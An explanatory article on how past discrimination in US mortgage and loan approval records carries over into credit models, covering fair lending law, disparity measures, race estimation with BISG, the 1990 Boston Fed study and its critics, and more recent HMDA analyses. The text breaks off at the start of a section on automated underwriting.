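# Discrimination in loan approval records and how credit models inherit it

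## How loan decisions are recorded and turned into credit models

A credit model is a computer program that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to repay, or recommends whether to approve the loan. Lenders build these models from records of earlier applications, which include what applicants reported about themselves, what the lender decided and how the loans turned out. Some of those records show lenders treating women and members of racial minorities worse than comparable applicants. A model built on such records can repeat that treatment, even when nobody at the lender intends it and the model doesn't use the applicant's race or sex. Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where mortgage lenders have to report the race and sex of their applicants to the government.

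In the 1950s and 1960s, before scoring by formula replaced their judgment, individual loan officers decided who was creditworthy, and few lenders used numerical methods systematically (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*). Some of the discrimination was open policy. Witnesses told Congress about lenders that required single women to find a male co-signer for a mortgage. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically" from attributes of the applicant and the transaction. Applying a rule this way leaves no room for a loan officer's prejudice, but someone has to derive the rule from data, and the data often describe decisions that loan officers made.

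### From the application form to the training set

Suppose a woman applies for a $12,000 car loan. She gives her income, her employer, how long she has worked there and her monthly rent, and the lender adds a credit report listing her debts and any late payments. A loan officer or an existing model then approves or refuses her. The lender stores all of this in a file, the lending record, and if it makes the loan, it adds each month whether she has paid. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules on consumer credit, requires lenders to keep application records, including any note of the action taken, for 25 months (12 for most business credit).

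When the lender wants a new model, its analysts turn thousands of these files into a table with one row per application. Some columns become the features, meaning the pieces of information that the model will use, such as income or the number of late payments. One column becomes the label, the outcome that the model has to predict. In logistic regression, a method that banks have traditionally used, the model is a formula:

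$$P(\text{default}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1x_1+\dots+w_kx_k)}}$$

The $x$'s are the features and the $w$'s are weights. Training searches for the weights that bring the formula's output closest to the labels in the table. Newer methods such as gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, can fit more complex patterns but need the same kind of table. After training, the lender runs each new applicant's features through the model and approves applicants whose estimated risk is below a cut-off.

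The features and the label only approximate what the lender wants to know. Kumar and colleagues distinguish the qualities a lender cares about, such as financial stability, from the observable stand-ins in the file, which can mean different things in different groups. In a hypothetical case they borrow from car insurance, a red car might indicate a taste for risk among most drivers, while Asian drivers might choose red because it is a lucky color and drive no more dangerously than anyone else. A model that gives red cars the same weight for every driver would then overstate the risk of Asian drivers who choose red.

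US law bars lenders from using race or sex in a credit decision, so their models are normally group-blind, meaning that neither characteristic is among the features. Another feature can still act as a proxy if it correlates with the missing characteristic. The textbook proxy is zip code, because of redlining, the practice of marking out neighborhoods where people of color lived and refusing to lend there. Removing zip code doesn't solve the problem, because other the variables in mortgage records, taken together, predict race better than zip code does, according to the legal scholar Talia Gillis, whose work Kumar and colleagues cite. Lenders do look for proxies. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work on fair lending as engineers, lawyers, vendors or regulators. One regulator described lenders' lists of green, yellow and red variables,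 with the red ones off limits. If a lender checks each variable separately, it will miss variables that predict race or sex only in combination.

### Past approvals or repayment as the label

For the label, the analysts with the car-loan table can use either the old decision, approved or refused, or what happened to the loan afterwards.

If analysts train a model to predict the lender's old decisions, it predicts what the staff would have done. Suppose the staff refused one in ten of the women whom they would have approved as men. A model that fits the records well will repeat many of those refusals, even if sex is not a feature. If the women in the records work part-time more often than the men, a penalty on part-time work reproduces some of the staff's pattern, and training will add that penalty because it improves the fit. Testing the model on records that the analysts held back does not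 help, since the same staff made those decisions too. Kumar and colleagues warn that fairness measures mislead for the same reason when the labels are biased. They also expect flexible models to do more damage than simple ones, because flexible models can identify race or sex more precisely from combinations of features.

Repayment is a better label than loan approval in one respect, because a prejudiced loan officer cannot turn a repaid loan into a default. Kumar and colleagues note that US law has generally accepted repayment as a fair measure of creditworthiness. But past discrimination still affects the data. Lenders observe repayment only for people they lent to, a problem that Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) discuss as "selective labels" in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*. The features may also reflect earlier refusals, since someone whom banks turned away at 25 has less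 credit history at 35. Loan terms affect repayment too, since an overcharged borrower has larger payments to make. Repayment data can mislead even without past discrimination. Kumar and colleagues imagine a pandemic that causes more defaults in one group than in others, for reasons that may never recur. A model trained on those defaults would keep counting them against the group.

### What US law forbids

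The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits discrimination in renting or buying a home and in getting a mortgage. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in all kinds of credit. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), reproduces the law's list of forbidden grounds for bank examiners. They include race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. People who share one of these characteristics form a protected group. Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) in response to redlining. It requires lenders to report data on mortgage applications so that regulators and plaintiffs can look for discriminatory patterns, but it does not itself ban any lending practice.

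Disparate treatment, one of two forms of discrimination that lawyers distinguish, means treating an applicant worse because of a protected characteristic. For example, a lender commits disparate treatment if it asks Black applicants for a larger down payment than white applicants with the same finances.

Disparate impact occurs when a lender applies a neutral rule that burdens a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient business justification. For example, a high minimum loan size might shut out more Black than white homebuyers even though it doesn't mention race. Courts have accepted such claims under both the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. However, the CFPB dropped the doctrine from its rules under the 1974 Act in July 2026 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026).

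### Measuring the difference between two groups

In this hypothetical example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and sorts the applicants by the strength of their credit files.

| Group | Credit file | Applicants | Approved | Defaults the model predicted among approved | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | 800 | 720 | 36 | 36 |
| A | Weak | 200 | 80 | 12 | 12 |
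| A | All | 1,000 | 800 | 48 | 48 |
| B | Strong | 400 | 360 | 18 | 18 |
| B | Weak | 600 | 240 | 36 | 18 |
| B | All | 1,000 | 600 | 54 | 36 |

The denial gap is the difference between the groups' refusal rates. The lender refused 20% of group A and 40% of group B, so the raw gap is 20 percentage points.

The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the other's, here 60% divided by 80%, or 0.75. Hurlin and colleagues trace the usual benchmark to 1978 federal hiring guidelines, which generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Lenders now use the ratio too, and several people Black and colleagues interviewed named it among their standard tests. The ratio can look reassuring when refusals are rare. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 96% of another has a ratio of 0.98, but it refuses the second group twice as often.

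The invented lender's ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths test. But in both groups, the lender approved 90% of applicants with strong files and 40% of those with weak files, so the adjusted denial gap is zero when the credit file is held constant. The raw gap arises entirely because 60% of group B has weak files, compared with 20% of group A. This is why a raw gap alone does not prove discrimination, and why, according to Kumar and colleagues, higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare the approval rates of *qualified* applicants. They add that HMDA data alone can neither prove nor disprove discrimination. Differences in who chooses to apply can also create or remove a raw gap before any lender makes a decision.

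A lender can still treat a group unfairly when the adjusted gap is zero, because the factors that the analyst chooses to hold constant may themselves be unfair to that group. Checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual default rates, separately for each group helps to show this. In group A, the model predicted 48 defaults among 800 borrowers (6%), and 48 occurred. In group B, it predicted 54 among 600 (9%), but only 36 occurred (6%). The whole error came from group B's weak files, where the predicted rate was 15% and the actual rate was 7.5%. Whatever makes a file weak in this lender's system is a poorer guide to risk in group B than in group A, so the lender probably turned away people in group B who would have repaid.

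A lawyer at one institution told Black and colleagues that the institution checks a model's calibration by comparing each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate, and considers the model low-risk if it does not worsen the disparity. A model can pass this check and still refuse one group far more often than another if their past default rates differ.

### Which records name the applicant's race and sex

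All these calculations require knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Lenders usually have this information for home loans. The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires them to ask anyone seeking a loan to buy or refinance a main residence for their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. If an applicant declines to answer, the lender must record ethnicity, race and sex as far as it can from the person's appearance or surname, so some of the recorded races are the lender's guesses.

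For most other loans, lenders may not ask applicants their race, color, religion, national origin or sex, under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. The Federal Reserve considered lifting the ban in 2003 but kept it, partly out of concern that lenders would use the answers to discriminate. Lenders may ask in order to test themselves for discrimination, if they tell applicants that they need not reply. Kumar and colleagues report that this is very uncommon and suggest that lenders may fear creating evidence against themselves. Small-business lending will be another exception. Lenders covered by the new reporting rule must start collecting applicant data on January 1, 2028, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*.

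Auditors of car loans, credit cards and other personal credit therefore estimate race. The common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines the applicant's surname with the applicant's address. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) sets out the calculation. For a person with surname $s$ living in area $g$, the probability of belonging to group $r$ is

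$$P(r \mid s,g) = \frac{p(r \mid s)\,q(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} p(r' \mid s)\,q(g \mid r')}$$

where $p(r \mid s)$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and $q(g \mid r)$ is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area. The CFPB's example is someone named Smith in California. (A real audit would use a much smaller area, typically a census block group.) Of all Americans named Smith, 22.22% are Black, and 6.03% of Black American adults live in California. Multiplying the two gives about 0.0134. The same products for all six racial and ethnic categories add up to about 0.0806, and dividing one by the other gives 16.6%. The address has lowered the estimate, because Black Americans are less concentrated in California than Americans in general. The method assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname has no bearing on where they live.

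Many lenders use these estimates in their own tests but often keep them from the people who build the models. At several institutions that Black and colleagues studied, only a separate compliance team could see them. One lender gave its developers an automatic bias check but limited the number of runs because it feared that, after 150 tries, developers could effectively work out the demographic information.

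The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had stated their race. It ranked people well. About 95% of the time, a randomly chosen Black applicant had a higher estimated probability of being Black than a randomly chosen non-Black applicant. But auditors can undercount groups when they turn these probabilities into firm categories. Counting only applicants with a probability of at least 80% as Hispanic yields 8,314 people, 25% fewer than the 11,073 who described themselves as Hispanic. The CFPB's tables imply a larger shortfall for Black applicants, with 5,210 above the cut-off compared with 11,871 who reported being Black. For this reason, the CFPB uses the probabilities directly.

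BISG, which estimates race from surname and address, makes systematic mistakes. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on race estimation for fair-lending work, reports a 15.1% error rate for BISG among Florida voters and cites Argyle and Barber's finding that the method often misclassifies minority residents of affluent neighborhoods as white. If affluent applicants are also more likely to get loans, this mistake removes successful applicants from the minority group and exaggerates the gap in denial rates.

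Using the estimated race probabilities directly tends to understate the approval gap. Suppose a lender approves 60% of 50 Black applicants and 80% of 50 white applicants, and each applicant has an estimated 50% chance of being Black. An auditor who credits half of every approval to each group will find a 70% approval rate for both and miss the 20-point gap. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) discuss this weakness in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* and cite a study of loan applications from 2017 to 2019 on Lendio, an online marketplace for small-business credit. In that study, Greenwald and colleagues found an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 points when they estimated race from images.

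To correct for this, Fisher and colleagues regress approvals on the race probabilities. If approval rates fall steadily as the probability of being Black rises, they can extend the fitted line to 0% and 100% to estimate the two groups' rates. This works only if surname and address have no link to approval except through race. Address is unlikely to meet that condition, so they estimate race from surname alone and adjust for the different racial make-up of income bands. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, the typical error in the Black–white adverse impact ratio fell from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2.

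When race is estimated, even the direction of a gap between groups can be wrong. In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) tested seven methods on 267,212 loans whose borrowers had stated their race. The loans came from the Paycheck Protection Program, the federal scheme for small businesses during the pandemic. They compared how often each group borrowed from online lenders, which differs from approval but poses the same measurement problem. BISG reversed the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and every method that classified individuals undercounted Black owners. A correction called BIRDiE, which like Fisher and colleagues' approach assumes that surnames have no separate link to the outcome, came within a few points of the true gaps among white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. It did less well in comparisons involving Asian borrowers, probably because their surnames also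 indicate country of origin, which has its own association with economic outcomes. For the other methods, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez assigned each borrower to the single most probable group, so some of the error may come from that step rather than from the probabilities.

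## Mortgage applications in Boston, 1990

Until 1990, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) required mortgage lenders to report only where they had made loans. Congress amended the law in 1989 to make them also report each applicant's race, sex and income, and whether they had approved the loan. The first figures, published in October 1991, showed that lenders had refused Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. In Boston, they had refused high-income minority applicants more often than low-income white ones. Lenders answered that this proved nothing, because HMDA data left out credit histories, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and other things they consider before lending.

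The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston (the Boston Fed), a regional branch of the US central bank, collected the missing information. Four of its staff published the results in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992), and a journal version followed in 1996.

### What the lenders' files contained

The Boston Fed wrote to the 131 institutions in the area that had received at least 25 mortgage applications in 1990. It asked them for 38 more pieces of information about each application, most of them from the standard loan form and the credit report. The survey covered 1,143 Black and Hispanic applicants, nearly all of those in the area, and 3,300 white applicants. The researchers picked the white applicants at random because matching them to minority applicants with similar finances would have meant deciding in advance what causes a refusal.

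Some lenders corrected their earlier reports as they went through the files. One suburban bank found that 51 applicants it had reported as Hispanic were white. After the researchers dropped incomplete files, refinancings and withdrawn applications, they had 3,062 left, 2,340 from white applicants and 722 from Black or Hispanic applicants. They grouped Black and Hispanic applicants as "minority" applicants because there were too few Hispanic applicants to study separately.

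Lenders refused 28.1% of the minority applicants and 10.3% of the white applicants, a ratio of 2.7 and a raw denial gap of 17.8 percentage points.

The new data partly supported the lenders. Among approved applicants, the median white applicant had net wealth of $93,000 and was borrowing 77% of the home's value, while the median minority applicant had $39,000 and was borrowing 85%. About 15% of approved white applicants had a poor credit history, compared with 23% of approved minority applicants. Minority applicants were also three times as likely to be buying a house with two to four apartments, which lenders consider riskier. However, debt payments took almost the same share of income in both groups, because minority applicants were buying cheaper homes.

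### Estimating the effect of race

Munnell and colleagues separated race from these other differences using logistic regression, the same kind of formula that banks use to predict default. The label was whether the lender refused the application. Little was known at the time about which borrowers defaulted, so the formula describes how lenders behaved and doesn't test whether their criteria were good. The features included debts, credit history, job stability, the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value) and the type of property. Unlike a lender's group-blind model, the formula also included race, as a variable equal to 1 for minority applicants and 0 for white applicants.

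The fitting procedure sets all the weights together. If refusals had depended only on the financial features, the weight on race should have been close to zero. It was 0.68, five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

A smaller formula shows what such a weight means. *Introduction to Econometrics*, a textbook by James Stock and Mark Watson, uses a version of the Boston data with 2,380 applications. An online companion works through its examples, and in *Probit and Logit Regression* it fits a formula with just two features:

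$$P(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(-4.126+5.370x+1.273b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's monthly debt payments divided by monthly income, and $b$ is 1 if the applicant is Black and 0 if white. Suppose two applicants each spend 30% of their income on debt payments. For the white applicant, the sum in the inner brackets is −4.126 + 5.370 × 0.3 = −2.515, which gives a 7.5% chance of refusal. For the Black applicant, the sum is 1.273 higher, at −1.242, which gives a 22.4% chance.

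The formula contains only one race-neutral feature, so part of the 15-point gap between these two applicants reflects differences in credit history and down payments. When *Application to the Boston HMDA Data* adds those and several other features, the weight on race falls to 0.688. An applicant with average debts and credit scores, a low loan-to-value ratio and no public record of default then has a 4.5% chance of refusal if white and 8.5% if Black. If the same applicant has a public record of default, such as a bankruptcy, the chances rise to 13.7% and 24.0%. The gap grows from 4 points to 10 with the same weight on race because, in a logistic formula, a given weight changes the probability more when the probability is closer to 50%.

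Munnell and colleagues summarized their result by calculating each white applicant's chance of refusal, then recalculating it with the 0.68 for race added. The chance rose by 56% on average. Applied to the 11% refusal rate for white applicants in the original Boston data, that increase gives a rate of about 17%. The ratio of minority to white refusal rates therefore fell from 2.7 to roughly 1.6.

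They also tried a second method that didn't need a weight for race, fitting the formula to white applicants alone and then applying it to the minority applicants. If lenders had treated both groups the same way, they would have refused 20.2% of minority applicants, compared with the actual 28.1%. Recorded differences between the groups thus accounted for 9.9 points of the 17.8-point gap, leaving 7.9 points unexplained.

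Loan officers had plenty of room for judgment. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy many US mortgages from lenders, suggested keeping housing costs below 28% of income and total debt payments below 36%. More than half of the applications exceeded one of these limits, but lenders could make exceptions. More than four in five applicants had at least one blemish on their application. Minority applicants with none had a 97% chance of approval, so Munnell and colleagues suspected that the difference arose when loan officers decided whose faults to overlook.

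This makes discrimination hard to find in any single file, since nearly every refused application contains some fault that could justify the refusal. Refused minority applicants even had weaker finances, on average, than refused white applicants. The files also leave out anything that happened earlier, so the regression would miss it if loan officers discouraged some minority applicants from applying or helped white applicants improve their applications.

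### Disputes over the data and the model

The study influenced regulators and drew much criticism, some of it hostile. Browne and Tootell, who had helped write it, replied in 1995. They were defending their own work, but they reran many of the critics' tests and published the results. The reruns used the public version of the data, in which the weight on race started at 0.62.

Critics complained that the data were full of errors. David Horne, using bank examiners' notes on some of the files, reported serious errors in 57% of them. However, he counted as errors cases in which the applicant had declined a lender's offer of different terms, which the reporting rules treat as refusals. With Horne's corrected data, the weight on race fell only to 0.55. Another critic, Stan Liebowitz, treated large loans without mortgage insurance as mistakes, because Fannie Mae normally required insurance on them.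 Browne and Tootell pointed out that lenders had refused 40% of these loans and kept another 40% on their own books, where Fannie Mae's rules didn't apply.

Critics also showed that the result depended on fairly few applications. Researchers at the consulting firm Abt Associates found that removing about 20, mostly from minority applicants who had been refused, would make the weight on race statistically insignificant. Browne and Tootell objected that lenders had refused these minority applicants despite their good finances, so the test removed the most likely victims of discrimination. Their objection is fair, but the unexplained 7.9 points amount to only about 57 of the 722 minority applicants.

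Omitted variables were a more serious concern. If the formula left out something that lenders saw and that differed between the groups, the weight on race would include its effect. Several of the supposedly missing items, such as co-signers and gifts toward the down payment, were in the original study's appendix and made little difference. The hardest case was a survey question that asked whether the applicant's credit history had met the lender's own guidelines. Including the answer lowered the weight on race to 0.47, which was still statistically significant. Browne and Tootell argued that the answer didn't belong in the formula. Lenders had answered the question after deciding on the loan, and their answers tracked debts and down payments as well as credit history. If loan officers used their answers to justify earlier refusals, controlling for those answers would hide the discrimination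 the study was looking for.

Other critics, Anthony Yezer and two co-authors, argued that the formula had the wrong structure because applicants negotiate. Someone who expects a refusal may offer a larger down payment, and if white applicants can do this more easily, the regression may find an effect of race where none exists. They demonstrated the problem with artificial data in which race had no effect. Browne and Tootell replied that nobody had shown such bargaining to be common, and that recent homebuyers typically had only about $1,000 in liquid assets left to bargain with. They also replaced each loan-to-value ratio with a prediction from income, age and schooling, and the weight on race rose to 0.82. This test is weak because the estimated effect of the loan-to-value ratio became too imprecise. In a more informative test, they fixed that effect at a very low or a very high value, which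 left the weight on race between 0.62 and 0.70.

Economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, examined the study independently. Glennon and Stengel (1994), in *An Evaluation of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's Study*, agreed with several criticisms. They found many data errors, but correcting the obvious ones barely changed the results. They also thought it unrealistic that a rise in the loan-to-value ratio from 50% to 55% should count as much as a rise from 85% to 90%. They let the effects of debt and loan size change above the industry's usual limits and added education and time in the occupation. On the same 1,367 applications, the weight on race fell from 0.98 with the original formula to 0.71 with theirs, which was still large. Their formula also better explained which applicants lenders refused, so the original had probably attributed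 too much to race, at least among these lenders.

In a separate analysis, Glennon and Stengel attributed 44% of the denial gap to different treatment and the rest to applicants' characteristics. They described the 44% as less than the 56% that the Boston Fed had found. This comparison appears to be mistaken, because they counted the 7.9 points from the Boston Fed's second method as explained by characteristics, whereas Munnell and colleagues had reported them as unexplained. Since 7.9 points is 44% of the 17.8-point gap, the two analyses agree. Both used the same survey, so the agreement confirms the calculation but adds no new evidence about lenders. Glennon and Stengel called their overall verdict a "qualified confirmation" and warned that the data could not settle every question about the formula.

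### Which applicants faced the gap

Bostic (1996), in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Lending*, allowed race to change the weight on each of the other features, instead of using a single weight for race, which assumes that lenders penalize every minority applicant in the same way. High debts counted more heavily against minority applicants than against white ones, while a high loan-to-value ratio counted less heavily against them.

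The two effects roughly canceled out for applicants with clean credit or high incomes, but not for the rest, whom Bostic called "marginal". Among applicants with a bad record on consumer debts but otherwise average characteristics, minority applicants had a 14.6% chance of refusal and white applicants had a 6.9% chance. For applicants with clean credit, the estimated gap was 2.4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Bostic concluded that the data refuted the claim of general discrimination in mortgage lending.

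That conclusion is too strong. Failing to detect a gap among applicants with clean credit does not show that there was none, and only 355 applicants in the sample fit Bostic's description of that group. The original formula also implies a small gap for strong applicants and a larger one for weak applicants, as in the bankruptcy example. More than four in five applicants had some blemish, so marginal applicants were not a small minority. The pattern in the debt ratios may be fragile too. In the textbook's companion, allowing the weights on two debt ratios to vary by race showed no significant difference in the smaller version of the data.

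Bostic also argued that the gap among marginal applicants might have an economic cause. For instance, minority borrowers with heavy debts might have less wealth to fall back on if they lost their jobs. But using race as a signal of risk is disparate treatment and, as Bostic acknowledged, is illegal even when the signal is accurate. The economic explanation would clear the lenders only if they had responded to something in applicants' finances that the survey missed, rather than to race.

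### Why similar default rates do not rule out discrimination

The most persistent criticism concerned default rates, not the regression. Critics argued that if lenders hold minority applicants to a higher standard, minority borrowers should default less often than white borrowers. Peter Brimelow and Leslie Spencer made this case in *Forbes* in 1993, and the economist Gary Becker repeated it in *Business Week*. They cited figures in the Boston Fed study showing similar foreclosure rates in white and minority neighborhoods.

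Those figures were a poor measure of how minority borrowers repaid. They included properties whose owners lived elsewhere, they didn't record the owners' race, and more than half of the minority applicants in the survey planned to buy in mostly white areas. But Browne and Tootell used an invented example to show that the argument would have failed even with perfect data. In the table, lenders approve white applicants with up to a 5% chance of default but minority applicants with only up to a 4% chance.

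| Chance of default | White applicants | Minority applicants, same risks as white | Minority applicants, higher risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 1–2% | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| 2–3% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 3–4% | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| 4–5% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Over 5% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| **Refused** | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| **Average default rate among borrowers** | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.4% |

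If minority applicants have the same spread of risks as white applicants, the critics' test works. The stricter cut-off removes the riskiest minority borrowers, and the default rate among the rest falls to 1.8%, below the white rate of 2.3%. In the last column, fewer minority applicants are very safe and more fall in the middle. Lenders still refuse minority applicants with a 4–5% risk while lending to white applicants with the same risk, yet minority borrowers default slightly more often than white borrowers, at 2.4%. Someone looking only at default rates would conclude that lenders had been fair, or even lenient. The stricter rule did lower the minority default rate, which would have been about 2.8% with the same 5% cut-off for everyone.

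Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Discrimination of this kind affects applicants near the cut-off, or margin, but a group's average default rate also includes borrowers who qualified easily. The average can differ between two groups because their safer borrowers differ, regardless of how the lender treats applicants near the cut-off. For the same reason, a higher default rate in one group does not prove that lenders favored it.

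Boston resembled the last column. Approved minority applicants had less wealth, smaller down payments and worse credit histories than approved white applicants. The critics' test also assumes that lenders can predict default accurately and that they discriminate by setting a stricter cut-off for minority applicants. A loan officer who dislikes Black applicants may refuse safe and risky ones alike, which leaves the average default rate unchanged. Comparing defaults among borrowers with similar finances would be a better test, but it requires the full list of relevant features, so it has the same omitted-variable problem as the original study.

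### Later use in teaching

The Boston data became a standard example in statistics courses. EconBiz, a catalogue of economics literature, lists two versions issued with Stock and Watson's textbook in 2003, one with 2,925 applications and one with 2,380. An econometrics package for the programming language R includes the data, and R Documentation's *HMDA* includes code for the textbook's regressions. Universities also set exercises on the data. UC3M's *Probability Models*, for example, includes an exercise in which students investigate refusals using the applicant's debt ratio and race.

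To protect confidentiality, the Boston Fed removed the lenders' identities, the census tracts and details of the applicants' occupations before releasing the data in 1993. Students therefore cannot repeat every check in the original study. For example, they cannot fit the formula separately to the lenders with the most minority applicants and to all the others. Munnell and colleagues did this and found a significant effect of race in both groups.

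## US mortgage records since 2018

In 1990 the Boston Fed had to ask lenders for credit histories and loan-to-value ratios because the HMDA data left them out. Since 2018 most large lenders have had to report credit scores, loan-to-value ratios and many other details for every mortgage application. Researchers have used these records to repeat the Boston comparison on millions of applications nationwide. Among applicants with similar finances, lenders refuse Black applicants about 2 to 3 percentage points more often than white applicants. In Boston, the gap for minority applicants was about 8 points. Researchers disagree about how much of the 2 to 3 point gap is discrimination.

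### What lenders report and what the public can see

The new fields include the applicant's credit score, loan-to-value ratio and debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of monthly income). Lenders must also give a reason for each refusal. Many lenders use an automated underwriting system, which is software that recommends approving a loan or referring it for review. They must report which system they used and what it recommended. Some small lenders can leave out the new fields. About half of US mortgage lenders report under HMDA, but they make around 90% of the loans, according to figures cited in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, 2024).

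The CFPB publishes applicants' debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios but withholds their credit scores and the underwriting software's recommendations to protect their privacy. Even the confidential version lacks prior bankruptcies and any record of how promptly applicants answered requests for documents, as the litigation consultants Chernin, Oka and Oswald (2025) point out in *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending*. Using the public records of ten large lenders for 2024, they tried to explain each lender's decisions by race, debts, income, loan-to-value ratio and other characteristics. These factors explained no more than 56% of the variation in any lender's decisions. The public records are clearly incomplete, but as in Boston, a missing factor matters here only if it differs between racial groups.

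The news organization The Markup published the best-known analysis of the public records in August 2021. Its reporters compared more than two million applications from 2019 for conventional home-purchase loans, which have no government insurance. After controlling for 17 factors, they found that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than white applicants. The figure was 70% for Native American applicants, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40% for Latino applicants. Lenders' trade groups objected that the analysis lacked credit scores and left out government-insured loans.

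### How much of the gap recorded finances explain

Lewis-Faupel and Tenev could see the credit scores because they work at the OCC, the bank regulator whose economists had re-examined the Boston study. Their main results cover 4.1 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for 30-year conventional mortgages to buy a single-family home, the most common kind of loan. Lenders refused 5.3% of the white applicants and 13.7% of the Black applicants.

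To compare similar applicants, the analysis sorted credit scores into 10-point bands and the debt and loan-to-value ratios into 5-point bands, then used a linear regression to compare applicants in the same combination of bands. The weight on each group in a linear regression is the gap in percentage points, unlike in the logistic formula used for Boston. A final version also restricted comparisons to applicants at the same lender.

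| Group | Refused | Raw gap with white applicants (points) | Gap with the same credit score, debt ratio and loan-to-value ratio | Gap at the same lender as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.7% | 8.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.5% | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Hispanic | 9.9% | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 9.7% | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Asian | 8.7% | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

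Lewis-Faupel and Tenev put the reduction at roughly half, but for Black applicants it is closer to two-thirds. The remaining gap is large relative to the low refusal rate for white applicants. At the same lender and with the same three figures, a Black applicant is about 50% more likely than a white applicant to be refused, and a Hispanic applicant about 30% more likely. The Markup's figures for similar loans were 80% and 40%. The comparison is rough because the two analyses control for different factors, but it suggests that credit scores matter, as the lenders said, without explaining the whole gap.

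Controlling for credit score and debt in bands can change the estimated gap considerably. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev also analyzed a wider set of 11 million applications, which included refinancings and government-insured loans. When they assumed that each extra point of credit score or debt had the same effect, the Hispanic gap in this set fell from 4.9 points to 0.4. With bands it fell only to 1.7. Refusals jump at certain thresholds, such as a debt ratio of 50%, and a straight line misses these jumps. An analyst using the simpler method would have concluded that finances explained nearly all of the Hispanic gap. For Asian applicants in the same set, controls in bands widened the gap from 1.2 points to 1.7, so a raw gap can also understate the difference between applicants with similar finances.

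Comparing applicants at the same lender shrinks every gap in the table. This may be because minority applicants more often go to lenders with strict standards, or because the applicants who go to those lenders have weaknesses that the records don't show. If the first explanation is right, minority applicants face a barrier even when every lender treats its own applicants alike, and the last column of the table doesn't capture that barrier.

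Lenders also consider things that HMDA data omit, such as the savings an applicant will have left after the purchase. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev therefore calculated how strong an omitted factor would have to be to eliminate each gap. It would need to be linked both to refusals and to membership of the group. They measured each link by the partial $R^2$, the share of the variation left over by the recorded factors that the new factor would explain:

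$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{R^2_{\text{with the factor}} - R^2_{\text{without it}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{without it}}}$$

An omitted factor that explained 2.29% of the leftover variation in refusals, and 2.29% of the leftover variation in who is Hispanic, would bring the Hispanic gap to zero. Credit score explains 4.52% of the variation in refusals but only 0.74% of the variation in who is Hispanic. The effect on the gap depends roughly on the product of the two percentages, which must reach about 0.05% to eliminate it. An omitted factor as strong as credit score would fall short, at 0.03%, but one twice as strong on both counts would reach 0.13%. The Black–white gap would also remain with a factor as strong as credit score, but not with one twice as strong. The Asian gap would remain even with a factor three times as strong.

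Any single omitted factor is unlikely to matter as much to lenders as credit score, so this is decent evidence that one missing variable doesn't fully explain the gaps. However, the test shows only how strong a factor would have to be to remove a gap completely. The distortion grows with the square root of the product, so a factor as strong as credit score could still remove about four-fifths of the Hispanic gap. Several weaker factors could also add up. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev treat the remaining gaps as suggesting an upper limit on the effect of discrimination across the market, and don't call the gaps themselves discrimination.

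### What automated recommendations reveal about missing information

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, three Federal Reserve System economists, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), examined the effect of the missing factors. They used confidential records of nearly nine million purchase and refinancing applications from 2018 and 2019. Each application had gone through an automated underwriting system run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, which insures loans to borrowers with small down payments.

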